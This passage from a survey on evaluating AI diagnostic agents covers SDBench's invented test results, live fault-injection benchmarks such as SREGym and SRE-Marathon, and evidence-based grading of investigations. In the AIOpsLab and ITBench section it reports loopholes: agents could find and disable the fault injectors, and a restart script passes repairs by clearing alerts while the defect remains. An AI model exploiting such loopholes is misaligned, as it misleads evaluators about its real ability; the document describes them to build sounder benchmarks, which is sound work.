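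Each of those invented X-rays would look plausible, because most patients with A have the sign. A physician reviewing the replies one by one would find nothing wrong. The problem would appear only across many cases, where the sign would turn up in 100% of patients with A instead of 80%. The review of 508 replies was a good way to find obvious leaks, but it could not have detected this one.

Hiding the diagnosis from the Gatekeeper could create the opposite problem, because the model might then describe most unrecorded tests as normal. In the example, it would never report the sign, so the investigator would choose B for everyone and be right half the time. A useful but unusual test would then look worthless. Ideally, the Gatekeeper would report the sign in 80% of runs for patients with A, but doctors seldom know such rates for patients with a particular combination of earlier results.

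One published transcript shows how a diagnostic agent can receive invented results. Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on a new case on the day the journal published it. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart, kidneys and large blood vessels. She had Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in tissues. The transcript labels 12 of the Gatekeeper's 21 answers as synthetic, but MAI-DxO could not see the labels. Some of the synthetic answers also repeat recorded facts, such as the patient's two months of dry mouth.

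After 15 questions, MAI-DxO ranked Erdheim-Chester disease second, behind a condition that often raises the level of an antibody called IgG4. It ordered an IgG4 test. The Gatekeeper invented a normal result, and Erdheim-Chester disease moved to first place. The same round also returned two real results, one for routine blood tests and one for two measures of inflammation, but neither was specific to Erdheim-Chester disease.

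MAI-DxO then ordered a tissue biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones, and noted in advance which findings would support its new leading diagnosis, Erdheim-Chester disease. The Gatekeeper invented both results, and both contained those findings. The third test in that round, for a mutation in the tissue, had a real result that also supported this diagnosis, so MAI-DxO might well have reached the right answer without the invented results. The invented results were reasonable for a patient with this disease, but a single case cannot show whether the Gatekeeper ever returns the misleading or inconclusive results that some real patients would have.

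The biopsy also shows how SDBench could reward an unusual test too much. In a hospital, taking tissue from beside a kidney can cause bleeding, the needle can miss the diseased area, and the laboratory needs time to report. SDBench charges a dollar price for the biopsy and returns a clear result at once. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their costs leave out risk, discomfort and delay. An agent that immediately orders the most conclusive test may therefore do better in SDBench than it would in a hospital.

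The physicians used the same Gatekeeper and were right in only a fifth of cases, so its replies do not reveal the diagnosis to everyone. But any bias toward the correct diagnosis in the results it invents would most help those who make the most requests outside the record. MAI-DxO made 21 requests in the published transcript, while the physicians averaged about 14. MAI-DxO is probably more accurate than the physicians, since the gap is so large. Its 83.2% accuracy is less reliable as an estimate of how often it would be right if every result came from a real patient.

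Under the worst-case approach to missing answers, an evaluator would treat every run with an invented result as uncovered. If most runs resemble the published transcript, hardly any would count as covered, and the range would be too wide to use. A paired experiment would be more informative. The same agent would work through the same cases with the current Gatekeeper, with one that does not know the diagnosis, and with one that replies "Not Available". Park Jeong-min (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that Microsoft will release SDBench's evaluation code to researchers, which should make such an experiment easier for people outside the company.

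## Tests on live systems with deliberately injected faults

Nobody has to invent tool results when the agent investigates a running system. The evaluator starts a demonstration application, sends it simulated customer traffic and deliberately breaks it (fault injection). The agent then queries the broken system, and each tool call returns whatever the software produces at that moment.

### How a live system handles unforeseen tool calls

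Suppose an evaluator deploys an online shop on a Kubernetes cluster and changes one setting so that the payment service listens on the wrong port. An agent can search the logs for any phrase over any period since the shop started, because the log program runs each query on the data it has collected. The agent can also start a small program of its own inside the cluster and try to reach the payment service from there. The evaluator doesn't have to foresee this test, because Kubernetes runs the program and the program's connection fails for the same reason that customers' payments fail.

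If the agent then corrects the port, the next connection succeeds. In the coverage notation, a live environment covers (h, a) for any history h and any call a that the installed software supports. The evaluator doesn't need to store a tree of possible histories, because the system only goes through the one the agent produces.

An evaluator who injects a fault also knows what caused the failure because they changed the setting themselves, whereas the recorded cause of a real incident may be wrong or incomplete.

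### AIOpsLab and ITBench

AIOpsLab (Chen, Shetty et al., 2025) and ITBench (Jha, Arora et al., 2025) are benchmarks that inject faults into live test systems. AIOpsLab scores an agent separately on detecting, locating, explaining and repairing each failure. ITBench grades a diagnosis against an annotated map of how the failure spread between components.

A live system also lets an agent do things the designers never intended. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes that both benchmarks run their fault-injecting programs where an agent can find them and switch them off. A script that just keeps restarting programs would also pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, because restarting clears the alert even though the defect remains.

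### The 90 problems in SREGym

Clark and colleagues built SREGym to close such loopholes and cover a wider range of failures. The name comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping running services healthy. Each of its 90 problems has four parts, P = (E, I, F, O).

| Part | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E, the environment | Applications, databases and the software that manages them | A small social network with simulated users |
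| I, the interface | The agent's tools | Searches of metrics, logs and traces, and Kubernetes commands |
| F, faults and noise | One or more faults, sometimes with unrelated disturbances | The user service has the wrong network port |
| O, the oracles | One check of the diagnosis and one of the repair | The agent must name the wrong port, and the application must work again |

The agent submits a diagnosis in ordinary language and then tries to repair the system, without learning whether the diagnosis was right. A language model grades the diagnosis with a checklist. A program tests the repair by checking that the fault is gone, users' requests succeed, and the application and cluster are healthy.

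The faults range from disk errors and failing system calls to wrong settings and buggy application code. Clark and colleagues prefer to inject defects rather than symptoms. An agent can find and correct a wrong port, but if a tool is dropping network packets, the only real remedy is to stop the tool.

Some problems require several events in the right order. In one, calls between services time out after 50 milliseconds and can be retried up to 30 times, while users send 3,000 requests per second. A brief load on the processor makes the calls time out. The retries then add so much traffic that the overload continues after the trigger has gone, which engineers call a metastable failure.

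SREGym can also add noise, meaning short disturbances unrelated to the fault that end by themselves, such as a program that crashes and restarts. In the noisy runs, it injected two random noise patterns every five minutes, each lasting two minutes.

### What the agents diagnosed and repaired

Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for site reliability engineering (SRE), and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times without noise and three times with it, so each percentage below covers 270 runs. A run counts as an end-to-end success if the agent both diagnoses the fault correctly and repairs it.

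| Agent and model | Noise | Right diagnosis | Working repair | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| | Yes | 51.5% | 61.1% | 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | No | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |
| | Yes | 38.1% | 41.9% | 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| | Yes | 62.6% | 76.3% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
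| | Yes | 59.3% | 61.9% | 45.9% |

Noise lowered diagnosis rates by about ten points for three of the four combinations. The drop for Stratus with Kimi K2.5 was only six diagnoses and could be due to chance. Repair rates hardly changed, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time when there was noise.

The agents tended to settle on the first plausible problem they saw. In one case, a shop's frontend lacked a setting it needed to send requests, but no run of Stratus or Claude Code inspected it. Stratus blamed a low memory limit on another service, and Claude Code blamed the tracing software. Demonstration applications have other weaknesses, such as low memory limits, so an evaluator who knows the injected fault cannot assume that nothing else is wrong.

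Agents sometimes repaired the system despite a wrong diagnosis. In noise-free runs, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the system 89% of the time when its diagnosis was correct and 62% of the time when it was wrong. Nearly a quarter of all its noise-free runs ended with a working system and a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy, and sometimes it saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. A recording could not have shown these recoveries, but they also make a successful repair weak evidence of a correct diagnosis.

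The agents did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure. SREGym took 34 of its problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, while 13 involve faults or failure patterns new to SREGym. The figures below show end-to-end success without noise.

| Agent and model | 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench | 13 problems with new failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% |
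| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 39 runs per agent on the new failures. For example, Claude Code solved 11 of the 39 without noise but 19 with it, and noise is unlikely to have helped. The large drop for all three agents is more convincing than any single percentage.

One of the new problems simulates a failing disk. Reads from files on one machine fail from time to time, and the databases there crash with an "input/output error". Across nine noise-free runs of Stratus, Claude Code and Codex, no agent identified the fault. They blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application. None proposed checking the disk itself, for example by reading the operating system's log for disk errors or requesting the drive's health report.

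A disk health report might not have helped. Clark and colleagues produced the errors in software, so the physical disk was presumably healthy, and its report might have led a careful agent away from the right answer. A live system gives faithful results only down to the level at which the evaluator simulates the fault.

### Newer models on a smaller set

Models released since then do far better on SREGym-Lite, a selection of 17 of SREGym's faults. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each model's best end-to-end result on these faults as of October 15, 2026. Devin Oncall is a diagnostic agent from the coding company Cognition, and CloudThinker is another agent on the public leaderboard.

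| Model | Agent | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% |

CloudThinker also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra. These scores are not comparable with those for the full 90 problems, and the agents differ as well as the models. The sample is also small, so an agent that solved all 17 faults could still have a true success rate of about 80% on similar faults.

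A much simpler program with no LLM agent also does well on the diagnosis part. In *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026), the program collects data from the cluster by a fixed procedure and summarises the signs of failure in each component. Jev, a model that can only choose from a list of options, then picks the likely source and the best evidence.

In one case, a service kept running out of memory because other software had cut the service's limit from 256 to 16 megabytes at start-up. The program detected the mismatch, and Jev selected it as the key evidence. On an older set of 21 faults, 80 of this method's 105 diagnoses passed, with a median time of 14.6 seconds. Su and colleagues belong to the team behind SREGym, so they knew what kinds of faults to expect. Their result suggests that many of these faults can be diagnosed without the open-ended investigation that a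 live system allows.

### SRE-Marathon and overlapping faults

SREGym gives the agent one failure scenario at a time. The benchmark *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) keeps an application running for about 90 minutes and injects around 60 faults during the first hour, with about six active at once on average. It injects some of them through ordinary-looking code changes that pass the service's tests. The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes and gives it the alerts so far, but never signals that a fault has begun.

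For each fault, let a = 1 if the agent links one of the resulting alerts to the right incident, b = 1 if it names the right service and the faulty item, such as a setting, and c = 1 if it repairs the fault in time. Each is otherwise 0. With N faults, the score is

100 · (1 − d/2) · (1/N) Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

where d is 1 if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, and 0 otherwise. No agent did. An agent that links and locates a fault but doesn't repair it earns two-thirds of the credit for that fault. The benchmark records each run and calculates the score afterwards, without an LLM judge.

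| Method | Model | Linked | Located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 14.3 |

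Keep-agent, the best of ten methods, groups alerts by fixed rules and calls the language model once per turn. Runbook, a script that looks up one action for each type of alert in a table, came second without using a model. Tian and colleagues tested only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which they chose for their low cost, so 41.3 is not a limit on what current models can do.

The time limits also help explain the tiny repair rates. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, so the agent gets only two to six turns. In one run, Claude Code tried two configuration changes that didn't work and reached the correct remedy, undoing the last update, only two minutes before the fault disappeared. In separate runs with five faults that stayed until the end, the ReAct agent with Kimi K2.5 repaired half of them. Those runs differed in other ways, such as how often the agent got a turn,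 but they suggest that the agent can repair more when it has more time.

Knowing the true causes also helps less with grading when faults overlap. The evaluator knows every fault, but depending on the application, 39% to 76% of the alerts could have come from more than one of them.

### The dispute between live and recorded tests

Clark and colleagues argue that evaluators should test agents on live systems rather than snapshots. Real systems give partial signals and keep changing, and an engineer learns by testing a hypothesis and watching how the system responds. In their view, a snapshot reduces diagnosis to sorting through logs.

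This criticism is too harsh for Cloud-OpsBench, where agents must choose their tools and can consult stored connection tests. The agents' behaviour in SREGym also weakens the argument. Between 60% and 72% of their tool calls were read-only Kubernetes commands, and they ran about 19 to 28 of these on average before changing anything. A recording could in principle have supplied the results of most of these calls. However, Codex often started temporary programs to test connections from inside the cluster, and a recording would need to include those exact tests.

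Cloud-OpsBench (Wang et al.) objects that the same injected fault can differ in severity, duration and reach between live runs. The effect depends on current traffic, available resources and requests already in progress. Two agents tested in separate runs may therefore face different incidents, so a difference in their scores may not be due to the agents alone.

Suppose a fault is mild half the time and severe the other half. Agent A solves 90% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones, while agent B solves 80% and 40%. A is better at both, but if A gets a severe case and B a mild one, B is more likely to succeed. Repeating the test solves this problem as long as neither agent systematically gets easier cases, because the averages approach 70% for A and 60% for B. A snapshot gives both agents the same case from the start, but if the evaluator recorded a mild one, the scores would approach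 90% and 80% and wouldn't measure how well the agents diagnose severe failures.

It is less clear how much live faults vary in practice. Su and colleagues ran their program five times on each of 21 faults, injecting the fault afresh each time, and for every fault either all five diagnoses passed or all five failed. If each diagnosis of a fault had a 50% chance of passing, all five results would match only about 6% of the time. Differences between live runs therefore seem to have mattered little for this program. They could matter more for an LLM agent. They could also matter more for an overload that depends on timing than for a wrong memory limit, which looks much the same in every run. SRE-Marathon used different schedules of faults across runs, and one agent's scores on the same application ranged from 7.3 to 20.1. That range shows how much the choice of faults matters, rather than how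 much results vary when the same fault is repeated.

Wang and colleagues also object that every live run repeats the clean restart, fault injection and checks that a snapshot needs only once. Clark and colleagues needed 2,160 runs to compare four combinations of agent and model with and without noise. Claude Code took about 12 minutes on average to finish a noise-free repair, so its 270 noise-free runs alone add up to more than 50 hours of agent time. Evaluators can run several systems at once, though, and SREGym works even on a single laptop.

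A snapshot is better for comparing how accurately different agents, or versions of one agent, diagnose the same evidence, but a live test is necessary to find out whether an agent can restore a service and cope with the consequences of its own actions. In SRE-Marathon, for example, one method using Kimi K2.5 left users with about 50% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had intervened. Datadog, a monitoring company, uses both kinds of test. It compares versions of its diagnostic agent on archived data from past incidents, and it has published SREGym results for one of its models.

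### What the designers still choose

A live test lets the agent choose how to investigate, but the designers still choose the system, the tools and the faults. SREGym's largest application has about 40 services, whereas a large internet company may run thousands. Its tools are widely used programs with public documentation, so a model may have learned their query languages in training. It includes no company's internal services and none of the unfamiliar databases and query languages that Roy and colleagues described as an obstacle to simulation. Rachleff and colleagues, whose agent solved every fault in SREGym-Lite, write that investigations in production involve old, convoluted systems and huge amounts of data, and that agents there still stop at the first plausible cause.

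A newly started test system also has very little history. An agent that asks for last month's logs will correctly get an empty result, whereas a company's log service would return a month of data. The agent cannot look up how engineers solved a similar incident last year unless the designers add such records.

The choice of faults matters just as much. Tian and colleagues set the mix of fault types to match a 2022 study of severe incidents at one large cloud provider, which makes their schedule more realistic than an arbitrary one. But their code changes had to cause frequent errors or a restart within five minutes, which excludes a slow leak that takes a week to show. Designers can also inject only faults they already understand. To recreate the missing blob, they would have to know that a cleanup job deleted it and write a similar job. The agent could then investigate in any order, but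 an incident the company's engineers never explained could not become such a test.

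## Grading investigations that take different routes

Two agents can investigate the same fault well in different ways, which makes it hard to grade them by one standard. An outcome score depends only on the final diagnosis, so a lucky guess gets full credit. A process score depends on the evidence the agent gathered, and it may penalise a sound route that the evaluator did not expect.

### Matching steps and checking answers

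In Cloud-OpsBench's currency-service case, no running copy had the "production" label that Kubernetes required. Suppose an expert solved this with three tool calls, which listed the service's working addresses, the labels the service required (its selector), and the labels on the running copies. An agent lists the addresses and then opens the application's configuration file, which contains both sets of labels. It has learned everything the expert learned, but a grader that compares steps gives it 33% because only one of its calls matches the expert's three. Another agent makes the expert's first two calls and skips the third. It gets 67%, although it never saw that the labels differed.

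Grading only the answer treats all routes alike, but agents in Cloud-OpsBench pick their answers from a list of components and fault types, so they can guess correctly. An agent could see that the service has no working addresses, pick "selector mismatch" without checking any labels, and get the same outcome score as the expert.

Researchers training models to solve mathematics problems have faced the same choice. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared two ways of training a model to score solutions, using either the correctness of each step or the final result. Training on steps worked better with every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The paper names false positives, faulty solutions that happen to end in the right answer, as the main weakness of checking only final answers, though it adds that its set of problems may exaggerate them.

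Step-by-step grading of proofs, where a false step is an error, doesn't carry over directly to diagnosis. A log search that rules out a wrong explanation is good work even if it contributes nothing to the final account. Grading an investigation by the facts it established therefore makes more sense than grading its individual tool calls.

### The evidence graph for the currency service

Wang and colleagues do this with an "evidence graph". For each fault, annotators list milestones, which are facts that would support the diagnosis, and the tool results that can establish each one. The currency service has four milestones.

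| Milestone | Fact | Tool calls that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | The service has no working addresses | Listing the service's addresses |
| M2 | The selector requires both "app=currencyservice" and "env=production" | Describing the service, or listing it in the detailed format |
| M3 | The running copies lack "env=production" | Listing the copies with their labels, describing one copy, or describing the deployment that creates them |
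| M4 | The selector and the copies' labels do not match | Reading the application's configuration file |

A formula states which milestones complete the investigation:

M1 ∧ [M4 ∨ (M2 ∧ M3)]

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The agent must establish the symptom (M1) and then the mismatch, either from the single file (M4) or by looking up the selector and the labels separately (M2 and M3).

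Milestone coverage gives partial credit. Each established milestone counts as 1 and each missing one as 0. An "and" takes the average of its parts, and an "or" takes the best of its alternatives. For an agent that established only M1 and M2,

M2 ∧ M3: (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5

M4 ∨ (M2 ∧ M3): max(0, 0.5) = 0.5

whole formula: (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75

Evidence closure is 1 if the agent completed the formula and 0 otherwise, so this agent gets 0. The strict score makes sense because M1 and M2 don't rule out other explanations. The list of working addresses would also be empty if every copy had the right labels but had crashed, so only the labels on the copies can show that the selector is at fault.

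Coverage is harder to interpret than closure because it depends on how the annotators grouped the facts. If they had written the second route as a plain list, M1 ∧ M2 ∧ M3, the same agent would get 2/3 instead of 3/4. An agent that saw only the symptom and one that read only the configuration file both get 0.5, although the file reveals the cause.

A third score requires some milestones to come in a sensible order. In this case, the agent should notice the missing addresses before it examines the configuration, but it can look up M2 and M3 in either order. GPT-5 averaged 0.70 for coverage on the smaller application, OnlineBoutique, and 0.62 when order counted. The tools return the same saved results whatever order the agent calls them in, so a lower order score doesn't mean the agent ended with weaker evidence.

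Each case has a finite set of saved tool responses, so the annotators were able to scan all of them for alternative evidence of each fact. Two people with experience of running such systems then reviewed every graph, and a third settled disagreements. This process changed 9.4% of the graphs. On average, a graph has 3.0 milestones and 3.1 ways to establish each one. If an investigation needs three milestones, there are about 30 acceptable combinations (3.1³), before counting different orders or extra calls, which do not reduce coverage.

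### Right answers with missing evidence

GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 68% of cases on both OnlineBoutique and the larger application, TrainTicket. Nearly half of those correct diagnoses lacked some of the required evidence (33.1% of all OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases). Other models had the opposite problem of finding the required evidence but giving the wrong diagnosis.

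| Model and application | Right answer, incomplete evidence | Complete evidence, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 29.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OnlineBoutique | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 9.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 3.9% | 18.1% |

GPT-5 tended to stop early, after fewer than six steps on average in OnlineBoutique. Qwen3-14B took about 14 steps and often found what it needed, but then drew the wrong conclusion. An outcome score alone would show that GPT-5 is the better diagnostician, but not that the two models need different improvements.

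The program around the model also affects how much evidence the model collects. With GLM-5.1 on OnlineBoutique, the coding agent OpenCode and a method called Reflection, which reviews each draft diagnosis against the evidence, each diagnosed 84% of cases correctly. OpenCode collected complete evidence in 81% of cases and Reflection in 68%. OpenCode also made more tool calls, about 12 per case compared with 7.

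The missing evidence can vary greatly in importance. In one run, the shipping service had no working addresses and its selector was set to the label "shipping_service". The agent correctly reported a mismatch but never looked at the copies of the service, which were labelled "shippingservice". In another, a login service was trying to reach its database on port 34001. The agent confirmed that the connection failed and blamed the port, but did not check that the database was using port 3306. Both runs scored 0.75 for coverage.

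The third run had a much larger gap. The slowest requests to a product catalogue had gone from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the agent correctly blamed an artificial delay in the code. It never opened the code, where it would have found a three-second pause. The run scored 1/3 for coverage, and its evidence would also have fitted several other causes of slow responses.

### An audit of 100 incomplete runs

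A run can score 0 for closure because the agent skipped a check or because the annotators overlooked a valid route. To find out how often each happened, Wang and colleagues read a random sample of 100 runs by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B that reached a correct diagnosis without closure.

| What the agent had done | Share of the 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Stopped at a log message or event that pointed to the fault, without checking the faulty setting or resource | 73% |
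| Guessed from evidence that also fitted other faults | 22% |
| Established the cause by a valid route missing from the graph | 5% |

Giving full credit to the last group would raise closure rates by less than 2 percentage points. For GPT-5 on OnlineBoutique, the increase would be about 1.7 points (5% of 33.1%). The audit is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 5% runs from about 2% to 11%, so the true correction could be about twice as large.

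The 5% is a share of the incomplete runs, so it understates how well the annotators did at listing sound routes. If it holds for GPT-5 on OnlineBoutique, about 37% of that model's runs reached the right answer with sufficient evidence, compared with the 35% identified using the graphs. The annotators missed roughly one in 20 of the sound investigations. They knew the fault, could search every saved response and had colleagues to check their work, so an evaluator who writes down a few expert routes from memory would probably miss many more.

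This is encouraging for grading, but it gives little evidence about whether a test environment can answer every reasonable request. The annotators had to list the facts that prove one known fault, which is a much smaller task than listing everything a sensible investigator might ask before knowing the fault. The audit also covers only routes that the 12 recorded tools allow. Agents could not compare raw measurements or start a temporary program inside the cluster, so runs that relied on those steps could not appear among the valid alternatives. With more tools, the share of missed routes might be higher.

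The result also depends on what counts as valid. Wang and colleagues require the agent to observe the faulty setting or resource itself, and they do not grant closure if it relies instead on a revealing log message or on ruling out the alternatives. A more lenient auditor would have moved some of the 73% into the last group.

### Following the fault from cause to symptom

Other benchmarks grade agents against the path by which a fault spread. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from injected faults and checks each step from cause to effect, which avoids the guesswork of reasoning backwards from symptoms. Across 500 cases, 11 models named at least one correct service 76.0% of the time on average, but connected it to the observed symptom by a verified path only 61.5% of the time. They named the exact set of faulty services in 20.7% of cases.

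The dataset page *OpenRCA2 v1 (500 cases, 2026-05-02 snapshot)* (2026) describes a collection of 500 cases from three demonstration applications. The collection excludes candidates whose graph of effects contained a loop. An overload that sustains itself through repeated retries, like the one in SREGym, might well produce such a loop, so this rule may leave out some of the hardest failures.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined the link between answers and explanations in 5,000 runs. They tested nine agent programs with the model Qwen3.5-Plus on 500 failures, and one of them again with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent named the faulty service and then drew a map of how the fault had spread, which the researchers compared with a map they had checked by hand. If E is the set of links in the agent's map and E* the set in the reference, the score is

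2|E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)

If an agent draws three links, two of them correct, and the reference also has three, the agent scores 4/6, or 0.67. That is also the highest average any agent reached on the cases it diagnosed correctly. Switching from Qwen3.5-Plus to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised one program's accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%, but its score for links in correct runs rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. Agents were better at listing the affected services than at working out how the fault moved between them.

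These maps test the agent's explanation, which may go beyond the evidence it consulted. Lu and colleagues did not require a query to support each link, so an agent could fill in part of the map from general knowledge of how online shops or booking systems work.

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) instead records which objects the agent inspected. Its cases involve pipelines that turn raw data into reports. In one, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because the pipeline applied the previous day's exchange rates. The accepted evidence consists of three tables: exchange rates, payments and revenue. An agent that names the exchange-rate table after covering only one of the three gets an evidence score of 1/3, and any score under 1/2 counts as a lucky guess.

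Seven commercial models found the right cause in 48% of cases on average, and 18% of their correct answers were lucky guesses by this definition. Even for the most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 15% of correct answers were lucky guesses. All 75 lucky guesses came from cases with an explicit error message, where they made up 23% of the correct answers. None of the 105 correct answers were lucky guesses in cases where a figure was wrong but no error appeared. Error messages sometimes name the broken column, so an agent can answer without tracing anything. An evaluator could therefore reduce lucky guesses by rewriting the symptoms that agents receive.

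| Benchmark and models | Right answer | Right answer with required support | Share of right answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 on OnlineBoutique | 68% | 35% | 49% |
| Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 on TrainTicket | 68% | 39% | 43% |
| OpenRCA 2.0, average of 11 models | 76% | 62% | 19% |
| DataTrace, average of seven models | 48% | 40% | 18% |

The last column is not a fair way to rank the models, because the standards differ so much. Cloud-OpsBench requires all the evidence on one route and DataTrace only half of it, while a "right answer" in OpenRCA 2.0 needs just one correct service. DataTrace accepts only one path per case. Kwok and colleagues found that in 7 of 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route to the cause could fall below the threshold, so some of the answers DataTrace counts as lucky guesses may come from sound investigations.

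Process scores can still help improve agents. When Kwok and colleagues trained a model with rewards for inspecting the evidence, its accuracy on a separate set of cases rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of its correct answers that were lucky guesses fell from 16% to 5%. Lu and colleagues catalogued common faults in the agents' work, such as never comparing a measurement with its normal level or treating a silent service as healthy. Prompts and tools designed to prevent these faults raised accuracy in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark that the researchers tried.

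### SREGym's checklist and its judges

SREGym grades the answer by a more detailed standard and ignores the route the agent took. Clark and colleagues found that comparing written diagnoses with fixed labels often marked correct diagnoses as wrong. Their LLM judge instead compares the diagnosis with a description of the injected fault and answers nine yes/no questions.

| Part | What the judge checks |
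|---|---|
| Location | The diagnosis names the component where the fault began, separates it from components that failed as a result, and does not blame a healthy one |
| Nature of the fault | It identifies the mechanism, gives concrete details such as the wrong port number, and does not propose an unrelated type of fault |
| Scope | It blames no uninvolved component, includes every component the reference lists, and describes the impact correctly |

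Each part has three questions and equal weight, so the score is the number of "yes" answers divided by nine. A diagnosis needs at least seven to pass, so it cannot pass if it fails all three questions in any part, but it can pass if it omits the port number and one affected component. Because the judge receives only the diagnosis, an agent can take any route to it, and a lucky guess with the right details passes.

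To check the judges, Clark and colleagues had one human expert label 100 diagnoses. They report agreement both as a percentage and as Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Graders compared | Same verdict | κ |
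|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the expert | 95% | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 and the expert | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 and the expert | 85% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 0.94 |

Clark and colleagues take the close agreement between GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 as a sign that the checklist matters more than the choice of judge. The same figures also point to a shared bias. GPT-5.4 differed from the expert on 15 diagnoses and Kimi K2.5 on 12, but they differed from each other on only three. Because the verdicts were pass-or-fail, GPT-5.4 must also have differed from the expert on all 12 diagnoses where Kimi K2.5 did. Combining the two models' verdicts by vote would therefore have corrected almost nothing.

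Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge in the main experiments, agreed with the expert most often, at 95%, though it also powered two of the four agent combinations it graded. That agreement is high enough to separate a strong agent from a weak one, but not to confirm a small difference, such as Claude Code's 72.6% correct diagnoses against 70.0% for Codex. With only one expert, the study also can't show how often two people would disagree.

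A κ value needs careful interpretation because it depends on how varied the verdicts are. Two reviewers checked the reference maps in the study by Lu and colleagues and agreed on 97.4% of them, yet κ was only 0.59. Each reviewer accepted about 97% of the maps, so they would have agreed on 94% by chance. In the SREGym sample, chance agreement was about 50%, so 95% agreement gave a κ of 0.90.

### Whether a correct answer without full evidence should count

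The case for a strict standard is that a guess may work only on the benchmark. Suppose an error message can come from fault A or fault B, and 80% of the benchmark's cases with that message have fault A. An agent that always answers A is right 80% of the time without checking. At a company where A causes only 30% of such errors, the same agent is right 30% of the time, while an agent that checks does equally well in both places. Wang and colleagues add the practical reason that engineers should see the faulty setting or resource before they change anything.

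But a good engineer doesn't collect every possible piece of evidence. During an outage, each extra check takes time, and a log message that only one fault could produce may be enough. In the database example, MySQL's usual port is 3306, so an engineer who saw a refused connection on 34001 would have good reason to suspect the port setting and could quickly test it by changing it back. Complete evidence also doesn't guarantee a right answer, as Qwen3-14B's results show. These benchmarks don't show that it leads to better repairs either, because agents in Cloud-OpsBench cannot repair anything.

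The choice has a large effect on the score. The figures below apply the shares from the audit to GPT-5's results on OnlineBoutique.

| Which right answers count | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| All of them | 68% |
| All except guesses from inconclusive evidence | 61% |
| Those with complete evidence or a valid route the annotators missed | 37% |
| Only those with complete evidence | 35% |

The guesses are the easiest to exclude, because the evidence for them also fitted other faults. Most of the remaining difference comes from runs that stopped at a log message. Those answers are useful if an engineer will check the setting before acting, so 61% is a reasonable score for an agent that only gives advice. For an agent that may change a live system by itself, 37% is the safer figure.

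## Small case studies with practitioners

How strictly to grade a diagnosis depends partly on what engineers will do with it. Evaluators can learn this by letting engineers use an agent on their own incidents. Roy and colleagues ran such a case study after their restricted test on written incident reports, and they describe it as more realistic but much smaller. The agent could now query the databases that a team used for real diagnosis, so nobody had to simulate the answers.

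### Four weeks with an Azure team

Roy and colleagues worked for four weeks with the Azure Fundamental Team, which builds and maintains core services of Microsoft's cloud platform. Mainly through unstructured discussions, they asked about the team's difficulties, explained what an agent might and might not do, and learned which diagnostic services the engineers used. They then built tools for these services and demonstrated the agent on a small set of incidents in a chat window.

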